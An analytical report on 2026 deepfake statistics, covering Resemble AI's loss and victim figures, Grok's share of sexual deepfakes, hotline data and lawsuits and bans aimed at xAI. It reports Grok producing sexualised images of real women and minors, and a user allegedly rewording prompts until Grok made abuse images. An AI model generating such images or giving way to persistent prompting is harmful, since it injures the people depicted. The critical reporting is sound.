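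Together the 22 had a potential reach of at least 22 billion, more than half of the 41.2 billion that Resemble AI gave for all political disinformation in 2025. So the largest political fakes got a lot of press. Potential reach doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind, though, and a small audience can matter more than a large one. The Wisconsin congressman who posted altered videos of his opponent was in a race rated a toss-up, according to Ahmed. If 50,000 undecided voters in that district saw the videos, they could affect the result more than a billion potential readers elsewhere.

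### Losses of $6.95 million

Resemble AI verified $6.95 million in direct losses for the first half of 2026, against $1.28 billion for all of 2025. Taken literally, these figures would mean that deepfake fraud fell by about 99%.

The single $700 million case in the 2025 total explains only part of the fall. Without it, the 2025 total is still $580 million, or $290 million per half-year, which is 42 times the new figure. At the time, Resemble AI reported $347.2 million for a single quarter of 2025, which is 50 times the total for these six months.

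The better explanation is that very few cases come with a figure. In 2025, according to Resemble AI, 83% of the 289 consumer frauds and 71% of the 41 corporate ones had no reported loss. The entire sum therefore came from about 60 cases, and its size depended on the largest of them. Without a reported loss in the hundreds of millions between January and June, the total would fall steeply even if just as many people lost money as before. The company also changed its wording from "documented" losses to "verified direct" ones, so it may have applied a stricter test.

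Timing is another problem. Under a heading about $347.2 million "Stolen in Just 3 Months", Resemble AI gave the example of a French woman who lost $850,000 over 18 months to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt. The company apparently dates losses by when they become news rather than when the money was taken. It published the half-year report six weeks after the period ended, too soon for many victims to have come forward or for regulators to have added up their cases.

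The Australian investment scams show how low Resemble AI's $6.95 million is. Ahmed converts the regulator's A$7.4 million to roughly US$5.3 million. That is about three-quarters of what Resemble AI verified for the entire world in six months, and the regulator looked only at scams in one country that used ten public figures.

The half-year total also depends on what counts as a loss. Ahmed labels the North Korean job applicants an attack and cites the US Treasury's estimate that their operation earns $800 million a year. Much of that is salary that companies paid willingly, for work that somebody may have done, and face-swapping was only one of the methods. Counting half a year of those earnings, about $400 million, as a loss would make the total more than fifty times larger than leaving them out.

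### The 15 corporate cases

Resemble AI suggests that it found only 15 cases because companies keep quiet, fearing regulators, investors' reactions and damage to their reputation. It had already argued in its 2025 report that these frauds usually surface only through an inside source or whistleblower.

That is plausible. The Wall Street Journal learned about the North Korean operation from data taken from the operatives' computers, and Ahmed notes that one cell had got into at least eight companies within months. A count based on corporate announcements could have missed all eight. But some of those employers may not have known whom they had hired, so the case is evidence of undetected fraud as much as of companies keeping quiet.

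The other explanation is that there were few cases to report. A convincing live impersonation of a finance director takes preparation, and criminals can still get money with an ordinary email. Either explanation would lead to a low number, so the count of 15 doesn't show which is right. The fact that 14 cases had only one source doesn't show it either, since 81% of all incidents in 2025 also had only one.

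Companies also had the same reasons to keep quiet in 2025, so their silence can explain why the number of cases is low but not why it fell. At the 2025 pace, six months would have brought about 20 cases. The count of 15 is about a quarter lower, and it leaves out the cases that Resemble AI later added to its database.

Security companies' surveys give much higher numbers. In a survey of 575 business decision-makers by Regula, which sells identity checks, 49% said their companies had experienced an audio or video deepfake scam, according to BetaNews' *49 percent of global businesses targeted by deepfakes*. If anything like that share is right, 15 cases are a tiny fraction of the total. But "experienced" can include attempts that fooled nobody. Regula's 2022 figure was 29%, but that survey covered a different set of countries, so the apparent rise is unreliable.

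*Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports a newer survey by Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud. In it, 93% of leaders feared their companies were unprepared, but that fear isn't evidence that attacks took place. These surveys support the idea that many attempts stay out of the news, but they can't show how many succeed.

### Where the $2.24 billion may come from

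Resemble AI estimates that companies that permitted or distributed the documented images could face up to $2.24 billion in civil liability under US law. The press coverage gives the figure without the method used to calculate it. The estimate is not a total of fines, settlements or damages claimed in existing lawsuits.

Resemble AI most likely reached $2.24 billion by assuming a fixed sum per victim. A 2022 federal law, 15 U.S.C. § 6851, lets people claim $150,000 in damages, without proving a financial loss, if someone discloses their intimate images without consent. Dividing $2.24 billion by $150,000 gives about 14,900 people, which is close to the report's 15,736 victims but about 800 short. Counting all 15,736 would have given $2.36 billion.

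Those 800 could be the victims of the 684 attacks that involved no sexual images, and they would have no claim under this law. Each of those attacks would then have had slightly more than one documented victim on average, and the 137 sexual attacks would have had an average of about 109. This split is believable because a scam story often describes one person, while a school or website case can involve dozens or hundreds. However, it is only an inference from arithmetic. If it is correct, about 95% of the documented victims were victims of sexual imagery.

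Victims of child sexual exploitation can also claim $150,000 under another federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2255, known as Masha's Law. Ahmed reported in his digest of 3 September that a class action against xAI relies on it. Resemble AI could have based its figure on either law, or on one for adults and the other for children.

Other possible bases for the estimate fit less well. Minnesota's ban on nudification carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, according to Ahmed. At that maximum, the estimate would imply 4,480 violations, but the ban applies in only one state and took effect on 1 August, after the half-year ended. Dividing the estimate among three million images gives about $750 each, which is also the minimum fixed award per work in American copyright law. That match is probably a coincidence, which is a reason not to trust the first match too much.

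If the $150,000 basis is right, the estimate assumes that every victim could sue in the United States, find a company legally responsible and win. The 2022 law is aimed at whoever discloses an image, so a company that merely "permitted" one has an obvious defence. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis. Congress wrote it with real photographs in mind, and it is uncertain whether it applies to AI-made ones. The Senate has passed a bill to give victims of sexual deepfakes a clear right to sue, but House leaders had scheduled no vote by late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

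The estimate could be far too low because it would cover only documented victims, and most of the people in Grok's pictures probably aren't among them. If 100,000 of those people had valid claims at $150,000 each, the total would be $15 billion.

The Riverfront Times reported that SpaceX set aside $530 million in its prospectus for litigation over Grok's image generation. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described what is evidently the same sum, converted to more than €460 million, as the legal risks connected with Grok. This is about a quarter of Resemble AI's estimate, but the two figures are compatible because SpaceX was assessing its own exposure, while Resemble AI was estimating the most that several companies might owe under US law alone.

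The Riverfront Times also compared the $2.24 billion with the $6.95 million and concluded that most of the damage isn't financial. That may well be true, since victims also suffer humiliation and fear, but the comparison can't establish it. The $2.24 billion is a guess about future court awards, probably to victims of sexual images, and the $6.95 million is what a few victims, mostly of fraud, are known to have lost.

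## Do other counts of deepfakes show the same pattern?

No other count confirms that Grok made 87% of traceable deepfake files, because none includes a breakdown of files by AI tool. The AI Incident Database is the closest to a check on that figure. Like Resemble AI's list, it has more scams and political fakes than sexual deepfakes, and it links only a few of the sexual cases to Grok.

### Collections built from news

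The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, calls it a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Its editors group articles about the same event into one entry and record the AI system when the coverage names it. The database's *Unknown deepfake technology* page collects cases in which nobody has identified the tool. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the new entries every three months.

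The OECD runs a much larger monitor, which uses software to sort news articles into incidents and hazards. Two companies have counted only deepfakes. Surfshark, which sells internet privacy software, looked for election deepfakes in news coverage (Gibson, 2026, *Surge in election-related deepfakes*). The detection company identifAI counted deepfakes of all kinds (Biometric Update, *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation*).

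| Collection | What it counts | Period | Total | Figures by AI tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI's report | Deepfake attacks | January–June 2026 | 821 | For files only |
| AI Incident Database | New entries on any AI harm | November 2025–July 2026 | 365 | Tool listed where known |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards of any kind | Up to September 2026 | About 17,600 | Some entries name a tool |
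| Surfshark | Election deepfakes | 2020–September 2026 | 235 | None reported |
| identifAI | Deepfake incidents | 2020–2026 | 10,000 | None reported |

The totals also depend on what each collection treats as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for last winter's wave of Grok images, with 29 news reports attached by late November, according to its page on Grok. The OECD's software created at least seven entries, from *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026) on 2 January to *French Prosecutors Investigate AI-Generated Deepfake Scandal Involving Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) on 22 March. The later entries cover new investigations, which are arguably separate events, but four of the seven date from the first week of January. Anyone comparing the number of entries would therefore find at least seven times as much Grok abuse in the OECD's collection.

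Between February and July 2026, the AI Incident Database gained 49 entries on scams, 41 on political manipulation and 23 on sexual imagery. Only three of the 23 titles in Atherton's spring list and Atherton's summer list name Grok:

- Users on X had Grok sexualise pictures of Renée Good after her killing in Minneapolis.
- Users asked Grok to "unredact" photographs of women and children from the Epstein files.
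- A man in Pennsylvania allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

Some Grok cases don't name Grok in their titles. A later entry concerns a Rhode Island youth sports instructor accused of making child abuse imagery. Its title mentions only "AI", but the database lists xAI as the developer. Atherton also warns that the groupings don't measure how often each harm occurs, since they partly reflect which topics Atherton was researching at the time, so three in 23 isn't an estimate of Grok's share. Still, nothing in the list suggests that Grok was behind most sexual deepfake cases.

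Cybernews analysed the database's entries for 2025 and found that most named no tool, according to TechRound. ChatGPT appeared in 35 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The cases include copyright disputes and suicides as well as deepfakes, and nearly all of them predate the Grok scandal. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to which tools people use to make deepfakes, but better evidence of how often news stories leave the tool out.

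Surfshark recorded where deepfakes spread. X appeared most often, in 49% of the cases with a known social media platform, ahead of TikTok with 29%. X's share is close to the 51.2% that identifAI found, but neither figure shows which tool made the fakes.

These counts are not all independent checks on Resemble AI's. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor gather their own cases, but they rely on the same kind of news coverage as Resemble AI and so miss many of the same cases. Gibson does not name the source of Surfshark's cases, and Biometric Update does not explain how identifAI collected its 10,000, so either set could overlap with Resemble AI's. Moore notes that Cybernews drew its count of deepfakes of American officials from Resemble AI's own database.

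### Reports to child-protection hotlines

Hotlines receive reports directly, whether or not a journalist has heard of the case, so their counts are more independent of Resemble AI than any news collection. But they cover only child abuse, and their totals can be just as lopsided as Resemble AI's file count.

NCMEC received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure:

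| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon found, mostly in data for training AI | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or otherwise using an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | Over 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and prompting AI to make abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
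| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | Over 3,000 |

So one company supplied almost three-quarters of the reports. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all 380,000 of Amazon's reports in the first half of 2025 concerned known abuse images of real victims. Amazon had found the images by comparing its training data with a list of known ones, and none was AI-generated. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* calculates that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in those six months involved no AI-generated abuse material.

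The Grok figure doesn't have that flaw, since Grok did make the images that CCDH counted. But in both cases one huge contributor determined the result, and readers took it as a description of the whole problem.

NCMEC's data also suggest that companies rarely say much about how a file was made. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The reporting companies had marked only about 11,000 that way, although the reporting form has had an option for it since October 2023. Companies that don't mention that a picture came from AI are unlikely to name the generator. The number of reports from each company is no substitute for that information, because it depends on how hard the company looks.

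The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts assess each image, found 6,310 illegal AI-generated images of children in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Those figures cover only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes.

The IWF's results for 2025 show much faster growth in reports than in files, so the choice of unit matters even within one organisation's data. The number of AI-generated images and videos rose by 14%, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If both figures cover the same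 material, the average report contained about 36 files in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The IWF doesn't break these totals down by tool, but it did investigate Grok. In January its analysts found sexualised and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users boasted of having made them with Grok Imagine, according to the IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). People had been reporting Grok's images to the IWF for days before that, but Carroll's *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (2026) explained that none of those images had crossed the legal threshold. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal from Grok on X.

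CCDH estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, while the IWF found 6,310 from every tool in six months. The figures differ partly because CCDH included children in swimwear, while the IWF counts only what its analysts have seen and judged illegal. Even if all 6,310 had come from Grok, they would be about a quarter of CCDH's figure, so most of the winter's Grok images of children must be missing from the IWF's count.

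The dark-web images also show how uncertain attribution can be. The IWF said they appeared to come from Grok, based partly on forum users' boasts. MLex's *X’s Grok linked to child sexual imagery, Internet Watch Foundation says* (2026) adds that the images were later used to create more extreme content. If someone used a different generator for that step, a count that allows one tool per file would omit one of the two. Analysts can't tell by eye which generator made an image. They used to recognise AI images by an overly polished look, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025.

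Victims' own reports don't identify the program used either, because a child who finds a fake picture has no way of knowing what made it. Report Remove, a helpline that the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, lets British children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). That is more than double the pace of 2025, when it received 397 in the whole year. Some of the rise may come from children getting used to the question about fakes, which the helpline introduced in 2025. "Fake" also includes ordinary photo editing.

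### Where else sexual deepfakes come from

The most direct evidence on how many people make these images comes from a Common Sense Media survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17, which Ahmed summarised in July. Nearly half had seen something they believed was AI-generated sexual content. About 8% had made some, and more than 60% of that group said it showed people they knew.

If those percentages hold for the roughly 21 million Americans of that age, about 1.7 million teenagers have made sexual content with AI, and about a million of them have made it of someone they know. Resemble AI found only 137 sexual attacks in six months, so nearly all of this activity stays out of the news. The survey has no such time limit, and teenagers may exaggerate or conceal what they have done, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

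Ahmed reports that the teenagers used both nudify apps and general-purpose chatbots, but doesn't say how many used each. Other evidence shows that the apps have a large market. Ahmed reported in August that Meta said it had removed more than 340,000 ads for them between late 2025 and early 2026. The nudify app Kromix still ran ads, some for up to 46 hours, from an account that was at most a few weeks old and had no followers. Apple said Kromix added the prohibited features only after passing the App Store's review.

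These figures, and the 5.7 million users who reached nudify apps from YouTube and X in four months, show heavy demand. But they measure advertising and traffic, not the number of pictures the apps produced.

Openly downloadable image models leave even less evidence, because someone can install one at home, remove any filters and make thousands of pictures without any company seeing the requests. The IWF is worried about "uncensored" tools and commissioned polling on them, in which 82% of British adults wanted the government to make sure such systems are safe by design.

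### Why Grok's images are so easy to count

A researcher could count Grok's public images in January just by collecting the posts of one account, whose name identified the tool. Counting a nudify app's images would require the company's records or a leak.

Such a leak happened in November 2025, when an AI platform called Secret Desires exposed nearly two million sensitive images in its cloud storage, according to an entry on Atherton's winter list. If the leak had come two months later and Resemble AI had counted every image, the total would have been about 5.5 million files instead of 3.46 million. Grok's share would have fallen from 87% to about 55%, even though Grok made the same number of pictures. Some of the leaked images may have been ordinary photographs that users had uploaded, which would make the drop smaller.

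A calculation shows how far this can distort the percentage. Suppose that CCDH's three million images are in Resemble AI's total, and that the company traced another 450,000 files to other tools. Grok's share of the traced files is then 87%, however many pictures the other tools really made:

| Pictures that other tools made | Share of those that Resemble AI counted and traced | Grok's share of traced files | Grok's share of all pictures |
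|---|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| 3 million | 15% | 87% | 50% |
| 10 million | 4.5% | 87% | 23% |
| 30 million | 1.5% | 87% | 9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The first is very unlikely, because it would be true only if the news had covered every picture made on every private app and home computer, and named the tool each time. If each of the 5.7 million people sent to nudify apps made one picture, Grok's share would be about a third, but many visitors surely left without making any, and others made dozens.

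Cases that reach the news are often missing from the percentage too. In Mexico, someone made sexual images of at least 400 children from a school in Zacatecas and sold them online. In New Jersey, prosecutors accused a man of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. Both cases probably involved many files, but neither title in the AI Incident Database names a generator. In a New Hampshire case, the tool is identified only as a "mobile app". If the underlying news stories are equally vague, Resemble AI would have to exclude all of these files when calculating each tool's share.

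The table favours Grok in one way, by assuming that all of its pictures were public. Grok's app and website also produce pictures privately, and those usually become known only through an arrest or a lawsuit. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, who allegedly used Grok to turn clients' photographs into child sexual abuse material. If Grok had made six million sexual deepfakes in private, on top of the three million in public, its share in the nudify-app example would rise from a third to about 60%.

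Public posting probably inflates Grok's share, because it exposed Grok's output while most of the other tools' output stayed hidden. The size of the effect is unknown, and Grok could have produced enough private deepfakes to cancel it.

### Public posting is also a harm

The visibility of Grok's pictures was part of the harm they did to people, as well as a flaw in the statistics. When Grok answered a request under a woman's photograph, her followers could see the result, and they might include her colleagues and relatives. Anyone could save a copy before X removed it. Atherton describes the spread of such images as "effectively permanent". A picture that stays on a stranger's computer is also a violation, but the woman in it may never find out, and nobody else can judge her by it.

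Grok's high share is therefore less misleading than the calculation above suggests if the question is which tool published the most sexual deepfakes. The IWF warned in January that Grok risked bringing sexual imagery of children into the mainstream, and dark-web forums and home computers pose less of that danger.

But many pictures from private tools end up in public, as the Zacatecas images did, or circulate around a school. Others cause harm without being published. NCMEC has seen offenders make an explicit fake of a child who refused to send a nude photograph, then use it to threaten the child into sending real ones. The threat works only while the picture is private, so a child can be afraid for months of an image that no count includes.

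## What have regulators and courts done about Grok's images?

Regulators and courts have opened many cases over Grok's images, but in early December 2026 the ones most likely to change how Grok works were undecided. The European Commission had not finished its investigation of X, and a US appeals court had suspended Minnesota's ban on nudification while xAI challenged it. An EU ban took effect on 2 December. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a decision in June but could not fine the companies.

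The cases differ mainly in whom they hold responsible:

| Responsible party | Type of rule | Leading example | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who asks for an image | Crimes of making or publishing intimate fakes | British police investigations | Several had stalled by October |
| The platform that hosts it | Duties to remove images and reduce risks | European Commission's investigation of X | Undecided on 3 December |
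| The company that makes the model | Bans on providing nudification tools | Minnesota's ban | Suspended on 2 October |

### The people who asked for the images

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, even if the image is fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the crimes of creating such an image of an adult and of asking for one. Those offences took effect in February 2026, so they don't cover the images people had Grok make in the worst weeks of the winter. The sharing offence is awkward to apply to Grok's users because Grok's own account posted the pictures, so a user who had only typed the request could argue that he had shared nothing.

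According to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), several British investigations of Grok images have stalled because police couldn't identify the suspects, get information from X or pursue people abroad. The 244 arrests xAI cites all concerned child sexual abuse material, which American companies have to report. They have no such duty for fakes of adults, so a British woman whose photograph Grok undressed depends on her local police asking X for the user's details, and on X providing them.

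In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a child. The Act covers only images of nudity or sexual acts, which excludes most of Grok's bikini pictures. It applies to publishing an image or threatening to, so making an explicit fake and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act. In his digest of 3 September, Ahmed was still waiting for the first "major" federal prosecution under the Act, though prosecutors may already have brought smaller ones.

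The same digest mentions a ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago that may limit prosecutions over private images. The court held that the First Amendment may protect AI-generated child abuse images that someone possesses at home. The ruling builds on a 2002 Supreme Court decision about images made without any real child. That decision did not address altered photographs of real children, so the new ruling may not help someone who used Grok to digitally undress a real child in a photograph.

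xAI has also gone after users itself. The South Carolina man it sued in July is Terry Harwood, who is 67. xAI alleges that he uploaded photographs and kept rewording his prompts until Grok produced explicit images of minors. Ahmed described the suit as among the first in which an AI company has sued its own user over such material. It was still going on at the end of August.

The suit could help xAI in the cases against it. If a court finds that Harwood tricked Grok, xAI can cite the ruling when it argues that users are to blame. But by alleging this, xAI in effect admits that a persistent user could get these images out of Grok months after xAI said it had blocked them in January. The allegation also has little bearing on what happened that month, when users didn't need to trick Grok.

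### The platform that hosts them

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule.

The rule helps a victim who knows of a few explicit images and wants them removed. It would have done little about Grok's images in January, even if it had applied then. At CCDH's estimated rate, Grok posted about 550,000 sexualised images every 48 hours. A woman would have needed a separate request for each picture, and most requests about bikini pictures would have failed because those pictures show no nudity.

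The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for risks in their own services and reduce them before anyone complains. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

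Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. X might answer that its reports need not cover Grok because Grok belongs to xAI. But Vergnolle's conclusion seems right at least for Grok's public account, since it posted its pictures on X in reply to X's users.

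Regulators in the EU, Britain and Ireland all opened formal investigations within weeks of the scandal, according to the Riverfront Times. They enforce different laws:

| Regulator | What its law requires of X | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Assess and reduce the risks of its service | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Protect people in Britain from illegal content | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
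| Irish Data Protection Commission, which oversees X's use of Europeans' personal data | Have a lawful basis for using people's data, including their photographs | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission's case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared. In August, the Riverfront Times mentioned no decision by Ofcom or the Irish regulator.

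Vergnolle calls the Commission's investigation a test of the whole Act. She doubts the Commission will get results on disinformation or addictive design if it can't get them on child abuse images, where the law is clearest. She adds that the US government is pressing European regulators to go easier on American platforms.

Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, but CCDH's figure includes pictures that may be legal, so the law is a little less clear here than she suggests. To show that X failed to assess a risk, though, the Commission mainly needs X's own reports and can do without the figure.

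The matter is also a criminal one in France. Vergnolle cites a March Le Monde article reporting that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value.

### The company that makes the model

Most of the American lawsuits are against xAI as the maker of Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Oregon, Virginia and New Mexico have sued. The city of Baltimore has also sued, over what Ahmed describes as millions of sexual images from Grok's "Spicy" mode. If "millions" refers to CCDH's estimate, that description is too narrow, because many of those images did not require an adult setting.

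Victims have brought several cases of their own. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites some of them, and Ahmed and the Riverfront Times describe others:

| Who sued | Where | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk | New York | Grok made deepfakes of her, some from photographs taken when she was 14 |
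| Five people, in a class action | Federal court in California | Users turned their childhood photographs into abuse images with Grok |
| Two families, separately | Federal court in Arkansas | Users made abuse images of their daughters, who are under 15 |
| Jess Asato, a British Labour MP | High Court in London | Grok made images of her being prepared for sexual assault |
| Victims of child sexual abuse, in a class action | United States | xAI trained Grok on real images of abuse |

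The American cases over Grok's output may depend on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from most claims over material that somebody else provided. xAI can argue that its users provide the images, because they choose the photograph and write the request. The victims can answer that Grok created the naked body from the user's photograph of a clothed person. The second argument looks stronger, since the naked body causes the harm. But Ahmed noted in September that appeals courts had not settled whether the law protects a company whose model generates the material.

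The class action over training data mostly avoids that problem. It relies on Masha's Law and concerns something xAI allegedly did itself before any user typed a request, so blaming users is no defence. But the victims have to show that images of their abuse were in Grok's training data, and only xAI knows what was in it. If the court rejects xAI's attempts to have the case dismissed, it could order the company to hand over its records.

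In court papers from July, Asato asked for an order requiring xAI to install permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making such images of her, according to Ahmed. Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, supported her. Paying one victim would cost a company of xAI's size very little, but to obey this order xAI would have to make Grok recognise Asato and refuse to make the images. If she wins, other people could ask for the same protection, and a general block on sexualising real people might then cost xAI less than maintaining a growing list of names.

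### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota went further than any of these lawsuits by banning the tool itself. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let people use it to nudify a picture. A picture counts as nudified if it meets two conditions:

- It shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture didn't show.
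- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part was theirs.

The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. Software that requires real technical or artistic skill to use, such as Adobe Photoshop, is exempt.

Minnesota's nudification ban covers more than nudity. It uses the definition of an intimate part in the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The state accepts that the ban applies when a program alters a picture of a fully clothed man to show him in a Speedo. Many of Grok's bikini pictures from January would therefore probably have broken this law, though they fall outside the Take It Down Act. The ban has no exception for consent, and the state doesn't have to prove that a company knew what its users were doing.

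The fakes that inspired the ban were made long before Grok could edit photographs. Three women told legislators in February that a man they had trusted for years had made pornographic fakes of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, found out in June 2024. Legislators also heard that sixteen nudify websites had received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. They passed the bill by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

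#### xAI's argument and the state's reply

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It called the ban "overbroad" and "content-based", terms that matter a great deal in American free-speech law. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state normally has to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and few laws pass that test. If a law is neutral about content, the state has a much easier case to make.

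Minnesota argues that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do. This is the weakest part of its case, because whether the ban applies to a picture depends on what the picture shows. The state also argues that even if the ban isn't content-neutral, it would pass the stricter test.

xAI also made more specific objections, and the state answered each of them:

| xAI's objection | The state's reply |
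|---|---|
| The ban covers pictures without any nudity | People should decide for themselves how much of their body to show in a picture |
| It has no exception for satire, art, medicine or news | People can still make such pictures with tools that take skill, and parody isn't realistic enough to count |
| It stops adults from editing pictures of themselves | They can take a nude photograph |
| It punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules | xAI can clearly detect illegal uses but has not stopped them |
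| Laws against publishing deepfakes would restrict less speech | Those laws help only after someone has made the image |

The last reply is persuasive because a law against publishing doesn't help a victim who never finds the picture or can't identify the person who made it. Minnesota also cites xAI's more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC this year as proof that the existing laws don't work, while xAI cites them as proof that it enforces its rules.

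The state's reply about satire is less convincing. One of xAI's examples was a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state wrote that people may make this picture with Photoshop, which implies that they may not make it with Grok. But it then wrote that the ban exempts all parody, which would mean that people could legally make the picture with Grok too.

The two sides also disagree about whose speech is at stake. xAI describes Grok's output as pictures "that users create". Minnesota replies that, if so, xAI has no speech of its own to defend, and that it can't speak for users who want nudified pictures when its own rules forbid them. But the same description would help xAI under Section 230, which the ban expressly leaves untouched. If Minnesota wins this point now, xAI could use it in a later case over a penalty.

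xAI's most striking number is a hypothetical one. It calculated that 100,000 prohibited images would cost a company $50 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the maximum penalty every time, and the ban sets no minimum. Still, a company facing even a small fraction of that sum might block harmless pictures to be safe. In its complaint, xAI said it would limit its service in Minnesota and that satire and restored family photographs would suffer, as MPR News (2026) reported. Grok had indeed changed in the state by early September, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The state drew a different lesson from xAI's ability to do this. If xAI can switch off the feature in one state, it argued, obeying the ban costs the company little.

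#### What the judges decided

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to pause the ban and held a fuller hearing on 19 August. On 4 September he refused again without ruling on free speech, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reported. The Riverfront Times had expected the August hearing to be the first real test of whether such strict liability could survive a free-speech challenge.

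Frank's main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill before suing, and he thought a company that feared serious harm would have sued sooner. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

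xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October it won. The federal appeals court for the region put the ban on hold while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted, so it doesn't show whether the judges think the ban violates the First Amendment.

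The order is a little surprising, because in February the same court ruled against a state legislator for waiting too long to challenge Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. But she had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), while xAI sued before the nudification ban took effect. The judges may have thought that a three-month wait was acceptable.

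It is also unclear how much of the ban the order suspends. News reports describe the whole ban as paused, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July says xAI originally asked for protection only for itself. xAI's suit is against the attorney general, and an order that binds him wouldn't necessarily stop a victim from suing a company directly.

Minnesota may still win. A commentator told MPR News (2026) that the state's ban should be easier to defend than a California law on election deepfakes that a court largely blocked, because the California law restricted political speech. Much of what Minnesota prohibits, such as sexual images of real children, has no constitutional protection. Since xAI is challenging the ban as a whole, it has to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state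 pointed out that xAI had given no figures for how many lawful pictures the ban would affect.

### The EU's ban and the national blocks

On 7 May, the day Minnesota's governor signed his state's ban, EU negotiators agreed on their own, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The EU ban adds to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

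The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* describes what the ban forbids:

- selling or offering an AI system in the EU for the purpose of making such images
- offering one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them
- using an AI system to make them

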